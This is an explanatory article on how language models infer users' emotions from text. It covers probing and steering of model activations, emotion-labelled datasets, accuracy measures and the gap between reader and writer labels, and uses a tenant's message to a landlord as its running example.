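# How Language Models Infer Users' Emotions from Text, and What They Should Do with the Inference

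## What it means for a model to infer a user's emotional state

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and their users often reveal how they feel, intentionally or not. A model infers a user's emotional state when it works out from the user's text how they feel. Researchers look for this inference in the model's replies and in the numbers it computes while producing them. Those numbers may distinguish a frightened user from a calm one even if both would get the same reply.

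A user might write to a chatbot, "My landlord says Friday. Can you write the email so he gives me two more weeks?" The user uses no emotion words and doesn't explain what is due on Friday. Most readers would still guess that the user is worried, probably about rent or eviction, but they could be wrong. The user might be furious, or might have already signed for a better flat and want to move without rushing.

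### Affective states

A person's affective state is how they feel at a given time. This includes distress, moods and emotions. Emotions are usually about something (fear of losing a flat, for example), but moods need not be.

Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, arranged feelings around a circle with two axes. The horizontal axis is valence, or how pleasant a feeling is. The vertical axis is arousal, or how activated the person feels, from sleepy to frantic. Excitement is high on both axes and depression is low on both. When 36 students sorted 28 feeling words into eight categories, the words fell in a sensible order around the circle. But "afraid" and "angry" landed close together, so valence and arousal alone would barely distinguish a scared tenant from an enraged one.

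Russell's circle also includes "distress", halfway between arousal and displeasure. In discussions of chatbots, the word has a more practical meaning, which is suffering serious enough that a response might need to change, from panic to suicidal thoughts. Someone in flat, exhausted despair is in distress in this practical sense, but sits near "depression" on Russell's circle, well away from "distress".

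Recognising a feeling is different from having one. In *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, Russell (2003) separated the state of feeling good or bad, energised or drained, from the perception that something is pleasant or upsetting. Russell called that perception a "cold" process, which becomes emotional only when the perceiver's own state changes too. A solicitor can see that a client's letter is desperate without feeling anything in particular. Work on language models relies on a similar separation. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports "emotion vectors" inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 but stresses that they do not imply any subjective experience. Even if a model tracked a tenant's fear perfectly, that would not be evidence for or against the model feeling anything itself.

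### Why predicting text gives a model reason to track feelings

Developers first train a language model to predict each next word in an enormous body of text, mostly written by people. The writers' feelings affect what they write, so the model can learn to infer those feelings without being told them. In an example from Sofroniew and colleagues, a frustrated customer words things differently from a satisfied one, so a model that can tell which of them is writing will predict better.

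A little probability makes the point exact. Let *s* stand for the states the writer might be in. Then

p(next word | text so far) = Σₛ p(next word | s, text so far) · p(s | text so far)

The left side is the probability the model has to get right. The right side adds up, over the possible states, how likely the word is from a writer in that state, weighted by how likely the state is given the text so far. Suppose a letter to a shop begins "I have been waiting three weeks for this lamp", and that angry writers continue with "Unacceptable" 4% of the time and satisfied ones 0.1% of the time (the numbers are invented). A model that treats the two states as equally likely gives the word a probability of about 2%. One that uses the complaint to put anger at 90% gives it 3.6%. If most people who open this way are angry, the second model makes smaller errors, which training favours. The equation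 shows that information about *s* helps predict the next word, but not that a network carries out this sum.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) makes the general version of this argument, mainly about writers' beliefs and goals. A footnote lists emotion among the other hidden causes of text. The paper also tests the argument on a toy case, in which a small network learned to predict 10,000 short documents without seeing who wrote what. The documents came from three types of imaginary author, each type with its own set of beliefs. A simple classifier, given the network's internal state at the fifth item of a document, could identify the author's type 98% of the time. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for one type, the network produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

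In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network solely to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in a set of 82 million Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 internal units tracked whether a review was favourable. That unit alone classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.3% accuracy, against 92.9% for all the units together. Holding the unit at a positive or negative value pushed the network towards writing reviews of that kind. The network is old and small by present standards, but it shows the mechanism clearly because nobody had trained it on sentiment. However, the unit tracked the reviewer's opinion of a product, which can be negative even when the reviewer is cheerful.

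Learning to predict text trains a model to track a feeling only to the extent that the feeling affects what people write. If frightened and unfrightened tenants sent the same messages and then carried on in the same way, training would not push a model to tell them apart. The writers a model first learns to track are also the people who wrote its training text. The user becomes one of those it has to model only later, when developers train it to answer as an assistant.

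### Tokens, layers and activations

Researchers look for an inferred emotion in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a message. The model first splits the message into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then works through a stack of layers, several dozen in a typical model, and computes a list of numbers for each token at every layer. The list for one token at one layer often contains thousands of numbers, and researchers treat it as a vector, *h*, a point in a space with that many dimensions.

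The computation at each token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so the activations at "landlord" cannot reflect the plea for two more weeks, which comes later. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that a model generates its answer from the last position, so whatever it has computed about a text can affect the answer only if it reaches that position, directly or through the tokens in between.

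The standard tool for reading activations is the linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train separately while leaving the language model as it is:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the activation vector, and *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*. The product *w · h* multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The number *b* shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the shifted total into a value *p* between 0 and 1. A shifted total of 0 gives 0.5, and one of 2 gives about 0.88. For a worry probe, *p* is the estimated probability that the text deserves the label "worried".

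Researchers collect texts with emotion labels, record *h* for each, and adjust *w* and *b* until *p* matches the labels as closely as possible. For several emotions at once, they use a matrix of weights and get one score per emotion, which *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes as Wh + b. They can also fit a separate probe at every depth. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) does this at 29 levels of a model to find where emotion categories become easy to read from the activations. High accuracy at some level means that a weighted sum of the activations there is enough to recover the label, whose meaning depends on who supplied it.

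A probe only reads. To find out whether the activations do anything, researchers change them, which they call steering:

h′ = h + αv

The vector *v* is a direction in activation space associated with an emotion, for instance the average activations for fearful texts minus the average for other texts. The number *α* sets how far to push the activations along that direction; positive values add the emotion and negative values subtract it. The model then continues from the altered activations *h′*, and researchers observe how its output changes. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) uses values of *α* from −20 to 20 for one model but only −10 to 10 for another, because larger pushes made its text incoherent. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) sets the push at 1 to 5% of the length of *h* and compares the results with pushes of the same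 size in random directions. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether a change in the output comes from the emotion or just from disturbing the activations.

### Four claims about the landlord message

Suppose someone says of the landlord message that the model "picked up on" the tenant's worry. That might mean any of the following:

- The text contains cues to worry.
- The model's activations encode worry.
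- The model attributes the worry to the user.
- The attribution changes the reply.

People run these together all the time, and evidence for one then passes as evidence for another.

The claim about cues is about people and their language, and doesn't depend on any model. For the landlord message, the claim is that a deadline, someone else in control of it, and a request for more time appear more often in messages from worried people than from calm ones. To test this, one could collect many such messages along with their writers' own reports of how they felt, and check whether the wording predicts the reports. Even very simple methods can detect a good deal of emotional information in wording. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used stories about twelve emotions, written by a language model that was told never to name the emotion. Barenholtz represented each story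 by the average of fixed vectors for its words, which ignores word order and context. When a story about a particular emotion was compared with a story about another, scores from these averages ranked the right story higher 84 to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Evidently, a story's other words still indicate the emotion when the writer is told not to name it.

For the landlord message, encoding worry means that a probe trained on other people's messages returns a high value for worry here and a lower one for a close variant, such as "My landlord says Friday. Can you write the email so he knows I'll be home?" The probe must be tested on texts it never saw in training. It must also predict worry better than the words alone do, since otherwise it may be detecting only the contexts in which "landlord" and "Friday" usually appear. That could be called encoding in a weak sense,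 but people mean much more when they say a model recognises that a tenant is afraid.

Attribution also requires the model to represent whose emotion it is. In the landlord message, the tenant may be worried, the landlord may be out of patience, and the email that the model is about to write may call for a pleading tone whatever the tenant feels. A probe that detects worry at the end of the message could be responding to any of these. It would help to compare messages that use nearly the same words but change the person concerned, as in "My sister's landlord says Friday. Can you write the email so he gives her two more weeks?" A reading of the user's own emotion should shift between the two versions, though perhaps not by much, since the user may be worried about their sister. Researchers can also ask the model questions after the message and check whether its answers assume a worried user.

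The last claim, that the attribution changes the reply, matters most to the tenant. The model might include the number of a tenants' advice line, or write a pleading email when the tenant wanted a firm one. A kind reply by itself is weak evidence for the claim, because the model may be kind to everybody, and the word "landlord" may be enough to bring up tenants' rights even if emotion plays no part. To test the claim, researchers have to keep the message fixed, change the activations that represent the user's worry, and compare the resulting replies with those that follow an equally large but irrelevant change.

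Even a very accurate probe doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe finds. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's distinction between activations bearing information about a property and the system using that information for the task at hand. In experiments on two small open models, Khan and colleagues found that a probe could use eight emotion scores to tell positive tweets from negative ones with 89% accuracy in one model and 91% in the other. But when they removed the emotion directions from the activations, the models' own accuracy at the same task fell by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than it did after a matched removal of random directions. On sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was smaller and, after correction for multiple tests, not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the models ignore emotion, because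 their full activations held more information about sentiment than the eight emotion scores did, and the models may have used the rest instead.

Laubrock found a starker case outside emotion, in how models judge statements that contain a negation. Probes recovered the truth of these statements almost perfectly in every model, including several models that made little use of it in their answers. Those several were base models, which had not yet been trained to be assistants. The later training corrected the answers, although probes could already recover the truth before it. If emotion works the same way, two versions of one chatbot could give identical probe readings for the tenant's worry and still write quite different emails to the landlord.

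## Choosing emotion labels and measuring accuracy from text

To measure how often a model identifies a user's emotion correctly, researchers first have to decide what counts as correct. For the landlord message, they could use at least three standards. The tenant could rate their own feelings just after writing it (a self-report label), or strangers could read it and say what the tenant seems to feel (reader labels). The tenant could also fill in a clinical questionnaire such as the PHQ-9, which gives a score from 0 to 27 based on how often nine symptoms of depression have bothered a person over the past two weeks.

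Questionnaire scores, reader labels and self-reports can easily disagree. A tenant with a low PHQ-9 score may be terrified this afternoon, because the questionnaire measures depression over the past two weeks. Strangers may see panic in a message whose writer was cheerful and typing in a hurry. Self-reports can also be wrong, because people say "fine" out of habit and don't always have a clear view of their own mood. Still, the user's own report is usually the best evidence of how the user feels, and a reader label is a substitute for it. Reader labels are the right standard for judging how a message comes across.

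Most datasets use readers' labels as a substitute for writers' own, because researchers can hire readers for any text but can't reach the people who wrote old Reddit comments. This choice affects everything researchers build on the data, including probes on a model's activations, which learn to predict those labels. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, found that emotion directions from one dataset could replace those from another with little loss. That is good evidence that the datasets are consistent, but they could be consistent about how feelings sound to readers rather than what writers felt.

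### From word lists to trained classifiers

Rosalind Picard's 1997 book *Affective Computing* gave its name to the field that tries to make computers recognise and respond to human emotion. Its researchers have worked with faces, voices and heart rates as well as text. An early tool for text was the word list. To create one called ANEW, published in 1999, people rated English words for valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control one feels) by choosing from rows of cartoon figures. To score a message, a program looks up each word and averages the ratings. This works for "I am delighted" but fails for "I am not delighted", because averaging ignores how "not" changes the meaning of "delighted". The landlord message contains almost nothing that such a program could use.

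Trained classifiers learn from texts that already have emotion labels, and they can pick up combinations of words. By 2020 a common method was to take BERT, a network Google had already trained on a large amount of text, and train it further on labeled texts. Researchers can skip this further training by asking a large language model for a rating. They still use word lists as a baseline and sometimes as one input to a trained model. Tee (2026), in *Khaleesiyali at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, added word-list scores to RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, and comfortably beat the baseline in a competition on predicting people's own ratings of their feelings.

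### How five datasets got their labels

*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) is a dataset of Reddit comments labeled by readers. Three raters read each comment and named the emotions they thought its writer expressed. If no two of them agreed on a label, two more raters read the comment. The raters saw neither the writer's name nor the forum. At least two raters agreed on a label for 94% of comments, but three or more agreed for only 31%.

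*EmoBank* (Buechel and Hahn, 2022) separates what a writer feels from what a reader feels, which people often confuse. It gives the example of a headline reporting that Italy has beaten France in a World Cup final. The journalist may feel nothing, while a French reader may be upset. Five crowdworkers therefore rated each sentence for what the writer felt, and five rated it for what an average reader would feel. But the "writer" ratings are still guesses by strangers, so EmoBank contains no self-reports.

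ISEAR is a collection of short personal narratives, which *Only ChatGPT gets me* (2025) calls the oldest and most cited emotion dataset. Its participants described a time they had felt each of seven listed emotions. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) objects that a fixed list leaves out subtler feelings, and offers instead 33,679 Reddit posts in which people disclosed a total of 251 different emotions unprompted. EmpatheticDialogues, introduced by Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018) in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, starts from the emotion, as ISEAR does. A worker picked a word such as "proud", described a time they had felt that way, and then talked about it with a second worker who couldn't see the word. In both datasets, the label came before the text, and the writer's job was to illustrate it. A tenant asking for help with an email isn't trying to illustrate worry,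 so high accuracy on these two datasets probably overstates what a model can do with ordinary messages.

SemEval-2026 Task 2, a public competition, comes closest to measuring affective states as they happen. Workers in the US service industry answered the question "How are you feeling?" and rated their own valence and arousal at the same time, according to *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2* (Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues, 2026), which describes the system that ranked first. Emotions are still easier to infer from these answers than from the landlord message, because the question invites people to talk about feelings. Nearly half the answers are just lists of feeling words.

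| Dataset | Size | Labels | Who supplied them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISEAR | 7,665 narratives | 7 emotions | The writer, who got the emotion first |
| EmoBank | 10,062 sentences | Valence, arousal and dominance, 1 to 5 | Crowdworkers, from two perspectives |
| EmpatheticDialogues | 24,850 conversations | 32 emotion words | The writer, who got the emotion first |
| GoEmotions | 58,009 comments | 27 emotions plus neutral | 82 raters, all native English speakers from India |
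| SemEval-2026 Task 2 | 2,764 training entries from 137 people | Valence 0 to 4, arousal 0 to 2 | The writer, at the time of writing |

### Accuracy, macro-F1 and correlation

Suppose a test set has six classes, 82% of its messages are neutral, and a program answers "neutral" every time. Its accuracy is 82%, and it has not detected a single emotion. A different score, macro-F1, exposes this. For each class, precision is the share of the program's guesses of that class that are right, and recall is the share of the class's messages that it finds. F1 combines them:

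F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "neutral", precision is 0.82 and recall is 1, so F1 is 1.64/1.82, or about 0.90. The program finds no examples of the other five classes, so F1 is 0 for each. Macro-F1 is the average over all six classes, 0.90/6, or about 0.15.

Real datasets can be nearly as lopsided. Rashkin and colleagues point out that in DailyDialog, a set of conversations for learners of English, only about 5% of utterances have a label other than "none" or "happy". A program that told those two apart perfectly but never identified any other emotion would be right about 95% of the time. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) counts 36,308 GoEmotions training comments with exactly one label, of which 12,823 are neutral and 39 are labelled "grief". Always answering "neutral" on these comments would give 35% accuracy and a macro-F1 of about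 0.02.

Macro-F1 gives the class with 39 comments as much weight as the class with 12,823, so a few rare cases can move the score. The score also depends heavily on how finely the labels divide emotions. Demszky and colleagues' BERT classifier scored 0.46 on the full set of emotions, 0.64 when they merged the emotions into six groups, and 0.69 with broad sentiment classes. Scores from datasets with different classes are therefore not comparable.

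For ratings on a scale, researchers usually report the correlation *r*, which is 1 when predictions and ratings lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation in the ratings that the predictions account for. Some also report the average error, which can make a model that avoids extreme ratings look more accurate than it is. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on EmoBank. Qwen3-8B had the smallest average error but also the lowest correlation for valence, because it kept its ratings close to the middle of the scale.

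### Valence, arousal and distress

These are the main results for language models from 2026. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports the diary study in the last row.

| Model | Compared with | Valence *r* | Arousal *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Readers (EmoBank) | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Readers (EmoBank) | 0.66 | 0.34 |
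| GPT-5 | Writers (SemEval-2026 Task 2) | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Writers (diary study) | 0.67 | 0.24 |

The valence figures are almost identical, but this is partly luck because the texts, people and scales all differ. A correlation of 0.67 accounts for about 45% of the variation in how pleasant people said they felt, which is substantial but leaves more than half unexplained.

Buechel and Hahn found that a single human rater's scores for reader emotion on EmoBank correlated with the raters' average at 0.74 for valence and 0.60 for arousal. Each rater's own scores were part of that average, which slightly inflates both correlations. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, both small models, come close to a human rater on valence but score well below one on arousal.

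Models agree with readers' labels much more closely for some emotions than for others. In Inoshita and colleagues' tests on GoEmotions, the four models' answers correlated with the raters' at 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude, but only at 0.25 to 0.34 for fear and 0.06 to 0.13 for nervousness. The models did best on emotions that people tend to name or signal with a stock word, such as "thanks". Three of the four also greatly overestimated disapproval. A much smaller RoBERTa classifier, trained on GoEmotions itself, came about twice as close to the raters' spread of opinions as the language models did. It had learned how these particular raters label text, which may or may not make it better at identifying what the writers felt.

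Language models can estimate arousal well in some tasks. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) compared GPT-4o's ratings of photographs with the average ratings of large groups of people and found correlations of 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal. But averaging across many people removes what is particular to one person on one day, which is what a self-report records.

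The diary study shows the difficulty best. For 14 days, 19 people told a chatbot about events in their lives and rated their own feelings before seeing its estimate, in a total of 1,093 sessions. For arousal, the chatbot's estimates accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the ratings. A word list did worse, with a correlation of 0.32 for valence and almost zero for arousal. Some participants spoke to the chatbot, but the system transcribed their speech first and lost the tone. Eight of the 19 described times when the chatbot identified the right kind of feeling but misjudged its strength, including one who explained, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad."

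Most of GPT-5's large gain in arousal score in the SemEval competition came from people already in the training data, for whom Hryhoryeva and colleagues put examples of the same person's earlier texts and ratings into the prompt. With examples from other people only, on a different portion of the data, GPT-5 scored 0.36. It seems easier to judge how worked up someone is after seeing how that person writes when calm. Entrants also had to forecast how each person's ratings would change next, and adding the text made the organisers' simple baseline less accurate. Its correlation for valence was 0.62 using the previous rating alone and 0.43 with the text added.

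The table has no equivalent figure for distress, because none of the five datasets labels suffering by whether it should change a response, and none includes a clinical questionnaire. The nearest labels are fear, nervousness, sadness and grief. Models match readers only moderately on sadness and poorly on nervousness and grief, though grief is so rare that its figures are unreliable. The weak arousal results are also a problem, because Quan and colleagues use arousal to distinguish an anxious state (low valence, high arousal) from a dejected one (low valence, low arousal). A model that can judge only valence can detect that a user feels bad but can't tell panic from exhaustion. Their participants were also adults who were not receiving psychological or psychiatric treatment, so even the valence result may not hold for people in serious trouble, and crisis detection by chatbots needs separate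 tests.

Users' impressions are not a reliable measure of accuracy. Participants in the diary study rated the chatbot's understanding of them at least 5 out of 7 in 96% of sessions, but these ratings were only weakly related to how far off its estimates were.

### Measuring the gap between readers and writers

Two studies collected labels from both writers and readers for the same posts, so human readers and models can be scored against the writer's own labels. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 posts from 123 American social media users, who marked the emotions in their own posts using the GoEmotions categories. Strangers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race reached a macro-F1 of 0.32, and strangers who differed on at least two of these reached 0.28. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 0.40.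 The models scored higher because they found more of the emotions that writers had marked (a recall of 0.50, against 0.29 for the similar strangers), with the same precision.

*Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026) used six emotions and 1,440 posts, each combining text and a picture. Single readers scored 0.47 against the writers' own labels, and a majority vote of three readers scored 0.48. A small trained model scored 0.51, which was significantly better than single readers but not significantly better than the vote. Readers agreed with one another more than with the writers, scoring 0.57. Agreement among raters, the usual check on reader labels, can therefore be high when they are all making the same mistake.

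The same thing happens with models. In *Multi-Source Emotion Annotation in Children's Language*, Said and Villaneau (2026) had several models label what French-speaking children said about their parents. GPT-5.2's accuracy on valence was 90.7% when estimated from agreement among the models, but 71.0% when measured against experts' labels, because the models all tended to label statements neutral.

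Beating human readers is therefore easier than it sounds. But misreading doesn't explain the whole gap, because the posts left out some of what a reader needs. When Bagdon and colleagues trained their model on the writers' descriptions of the events behind the posts instead of the posts, its score rose from 0.51 to 0.60. In both studies, the writers also labelled the emotions their posts expressed, which may differ from what they felt.

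### Do words map onto feelings?

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett is the best-known critic of the idea that people's expressions reveal their emotions. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research on faces and raised three objections. People who are angry often don't scowl, so the link is unreliable. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache, so scowling isn't specific to anger. And the patterns researchers find in one culture or situation often don't hold in another. On this view, a system that detects scowls can't reliably tell whether someone is angry.

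All three complaints have counterparts in text. The landlord message shows that a frightened person can write without using any words that express fear. Li and colleagues illustrate the opposite problem with "I got a cup of coffee", which could go with almost any mood. The PoETIC benchmark (2026) tests this second problem more systematically with sentences from GoEmotions. When annotators imagined a context for each sentence paired with an emotion, they judged many more emotions plausible for the same sentence.

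But text can give a reader information that a face can't. The writer can name the feeling, as in "I'm scared he'll evict us", and can describe what happened, which helps a great deal. When Bagdon and colleagues sorted posts by how well readers had understood the event, readers' scores rose from 0.34 in the worst-understood quarter to 0.61 in the best. The natural reply to Barrett is that inferring emotion doesn't require a fixed code from words to feelings. Words and context only have to shift the probabilities, and for valence they clearly do. This reply seems right, and it supports a cautious estimate that someone feels bad. It gives much less support to a confident label such as "afraid", or to any estimate of intensity, where the measured link between text and feeling is about as weak as Barrett's argument would suggest.

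Culture is the hardest of the three to assess because the evidence is narrow. Bagdon and colleagues recruited writers from the UK and Ireland, Li and colleagues recruited Americans, and all the datasets in the table above are in English. Demszky and colleagues defend their choice of Indian raters by citing research in which Indian and American English speakers judged emotions along largely the same dimensions. But Li and colleagues found that readers from the writer's own demographic group did slightly better, and that telling the models the writer's age, gender and race barely helped. Some labels may not translate. EVOKE, a 2026 dataset of Korean and English emotion words, marks words that exist in only one of the two languages.

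People who write ironically deliberately use words that don't match their feelings. Li and colleagues note that "I love morning classes" may express joy or the opposite, and the sentence alone doesn't show which. Models can interpret some irony. In another 2026 study, *Understanding Irony through Explanations and Background Knowledge*, human judges gave high ratings to the explanations that GPT-4 and a specially trained Llama 3 wrote for ironic tweets. But explaining why a tweet is ironic is easier than deciding whether a stranger is being ironic when they write about their own misery.

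Writers also sometimes conceal their feelings. In about 10% of Bagdon and colleagues' posts, the main emotion the writer reported feeling differed from the one they reported expressing. Writers tended to leave out negative feelings and rarely added feelings they hadn't had. On these posts, the readers' score fell by 0.25 and the model's by 0.21. People may hide less from a chatbot, since Rashkin and colleagues cite research showing that people share more intense and negative emotions in private messages than in public. But people also change how they write in response to how a chatbot treats their emotions. One participant in the diary study grew tired of a chatbot that made too much of her feelings and began to soften her wording. From then on, her messages reflected how she wanted the chatbot to react as well as how she felt.

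## Training a probe to read emotion from a model's activations

Some choices in training a probe on labelled texts affect its accuracy more than the choice of model does. They also affect what the probe learns to detect, so a probe for worry that does well on Reddit posts may be useless on the landlord message.

### Collecting labelled text

The labels can come from the writers themselves, though these are slow and expensive to collect. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2025) used crowd-enVENT, a set of 6,800 short descriptions of emotional events. The writers reported which of 13 emotions they had felt.

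*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) uses far more text and takes nearly all its labels from a model. Qwen3-32B sorted 300,000 Reddit comments into neutral and the six emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman considered basic (joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust). It labeled many comments neutral, so it rewrote some of them to express an emotion, and it also wrote about 60,000 new posts. The final set has about 400,000 texts. Some of the labels are plainly wrong. For example, the paper includes a text labeled "sadness" that reads "they're all so beautiful!!!! you're amazing!!" A probe trained on this set learns to predict the label Qwen3-32B would give a text, so Zhang and Zhong treat Qwen's labels as reference labels, not as the truth.

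Synthetic text can also help keep a probe from learning topics instead of emotions. In real posts, people write about fear in connection with hospitals and about anger in connection with landlords, so a probe can do well by recognizing the topic. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) started from neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions. The versions of a sentence share a topic, so differences between their activations should mostly reflect emotion. However, models tend to embellish emotional text more than people do. Zhang and Zhong noticed that Qwen's rewrites were often longer than real comments because it added descriptive language.

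A probe can work with much less data. *From Encoding to Generation* used 400 situation descriptions from EmpatheticDialogues for each of ten emotions. With 80 training examples per emotion, the probe identified the right emotion 58.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 63.6% with 320 examples per emotion, but going from 240 to 320 added only 0.4 points. Past a few hundred examples per emotion, improving the labels would probably help more than adding examples.

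### Choosing the tokens and the layer

A message of 20 tokens has 20 activation vectors at every layer, and the probe usually needs just one. Researchers either take the vector at the last token or combine all of them, which they call pooling. The simplest kind of pooling is an average over the *T* tokens:

h̄ = (1/T) Σₜ hₜ

The argument for probing the last token is that the model produces its next word from there. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, Tak and colleagues found that the emotion signal grew steadily over the last five tokens. But they had asked the model to name the emotion, so the last token came right before its answer. They also analysed only texts on which the model's answer matched the writer's label. Their results therefore show where a correct answer forms, but not how often a probe would identify the writer's emotion correctly.

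Pooling makes sense because people often reveal a feeling early in a message and then move on. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (Di Palma, De Bellis et al., 2025) compared six ways of choosing or combining tokens in three Llama models. On tweets with six emotion labels, the best last-token probe for the 8B model (8 billion parameters) was right 69% of the time. The best probe reached 87% when it used the average, maximum and minimum over all tokens, joined into one vector. Both figures are inflated because they are the best from many combinations of layer and classifier, but that is unlikely to explain an 18-point gap. For telling positive film reviews from negative ones, the choice mattered much less (95% against 96%).

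However, the 87% came from the model's lowest layer, where a token's activations depend mostly on which token it is, so pooling them is close to counting words. In *From Encoding to Generation*, for example, a probe on the averaged embeddings, the vectors that tokens start with before any layer has processed them, scored 54.5%. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 54.6%. The 63.6% came from layer 11. A separate check is needed to measure how much of a probe's score depends on more than which words appear.

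Zhang and Zhong also tried the embeddings, but used only the last token and got 14% accuracy, which is chance level for seven classes. In a chat format, the last token is typically the same formatting marker whatever the user wrote, so it contains no information about the message until later layers add it.

Much of the disagreement over where models represent emotion comes from differences like these. The table lists the layer where each study's probe read emotion most accurately. The accuracies can't be compared across studies because the texts and labels differ.

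| Study | Model | What the probe read | Best layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Di Palma and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | All tokens, pooled | Lowest of 32 | 87% |
| *From Encoding to Generation* | Llama 3.2 3B | All tokens, averaged | 11 of 28 | 64% |
| Zhang and Zhong | Llama 3.2 3B | Last token | 14 of 28 | 78% |
| Zhang and Zhong | Qwen3 4B | Last token | 27 of 36 | 80% |
| Maheswaran and Desarkar | Llama 3.1 8B | Last token, after a request to name the emotion | About 26 of 32 | 81% |

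Maheswaran and Desarkar concluded that the prompt explains much of the disagreement. The 81% in the table is for tweets that followed a short question asking what emotion they expressed. Without the question, accuracy on the same tweets peaked at 57% in the lower layers and fell to 54% by the top layer. Their explanation is that a model keeps information about the emotion if it needs it to predict the next word, and otherwise later layers can replace it with something more useful. This is plausible, but it doesn't easily explain why a longer request with the same meaning gave only 56% at the top layer, hardly better than no request. How much the prompt matters also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026), probes did about as well with minimal prompts as with full instructions on two simpler tasks, judging film reviews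 and sorting news by topic.

Users rarely ask a chatbot to name their emotion, so results from prompts that don't ask for it are the better guide to ordinary conversations. For these prompts, the middle layers are a reasonable place to start, and the exact layer may not matter much. In *From Encoding to Generation*, accuracy was about the same from layer 8 to layer 17. To avoid choosing a layer that happens to suit one dataset, Khan and colleagues tested every layer on both GoEmotions and EmpatheticDialogues, averaged each layer's results with its neighbours', and ranked each layer mainly by the worse of its two results.

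### Fitting the classifier

Once each text has a vector and a label, training means finding the weights *W* and shifts *b* that make the following quantity as small as possible:

loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | h̄ᵢ) + λ‖W‖²

Here *n* is the number of texts, and *p(yᵢ | h̄ᵢ)* is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label for text *i*. The first term is small when the probe is confident and right. The second term penalises large weights by adding up the squares of all the weights, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because activations have many dimensions. In *From Encoding to Generation*, the probe had 3,072 numbers for each text and only 3,200 training texts, so without a penalty it could have come close to memorising them.

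That study is also a good example of how to avoid overestimating a probe's accuracy. The researchers set aside a fifth of the texts and chose the layer and *λ* using the rest, repeatedly training on four-fifths of those and checking on the remaining fifth. They used the texts they had set aside only once, for the final test. When they shuffled the training labels, accuracy fell to 10.6%, about what guessing gives with ten emotions.

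Most researchers use a linear classifier, because a more powerful one can compute part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. Zhang and Zhong's probe was a small two-layer network, so some of its accuracy may come from its own computation. This probably doesn't change the overall conclusion, because when Di Palma and colleagues tried twelve kinds of classifier on the last token's activations, a linear one did best on emotions.

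The weights also show that a model spreads emotion over many dimensions of its activations, so there seems to be no single "fear neuron" to watch. The probe in *From Encoding to Generation* was trained with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. The penalty removed 63% of the weights, and the probe was still right 60.9% of the time. No single dimension was among the 20 most heavily weighted for all ten emotions. Reichman and colleagues found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B, where on average about three-quarters of the units in a layer could each separate one of Ekman's emotions from the others well.

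Instead of training a probe, some researchers use a difference between average activations, as is common in steering. This method is simple and works with little data, but the activations for all texts have a lot in common. In *From Encoding to Generation*, the average vectors for the ten emotions pointed in almost the same direction until the researchers subtracted the overall average. Khan and colleagues found that one direction accounted for over 99% of the variation among neutral texts at the layers they used. When they removed such shared variation, the chance that a text with a given emotion scored higher than one without it rose from 0.62 to 0.88 in their smaller model, averaged over layers and emotions.

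### Testing on new sources

A probe that works only on the dataset it was trained on may have learned patterns specific to that dataset. To test for this, Maheswaran and Desarkar took emotion directions from stories written by a language model and applied them to other texts. Given two texts, the direction for sadness had to give the sad one the higher score. On crowd-enVENT with Llama 3.1 8B, a direction from the same dataset succeeded 96.5% of the time, and the one from the stories 93.5%. For fear in tweets, the direction from the stories did better, at 77.5% against 72.5%. These scores are well above the 50% expected from guessing, but picking the sadder of two texts is much easier than naming the emotion in one. The scores also come from whichever layer worked best for each emotion and dataset.

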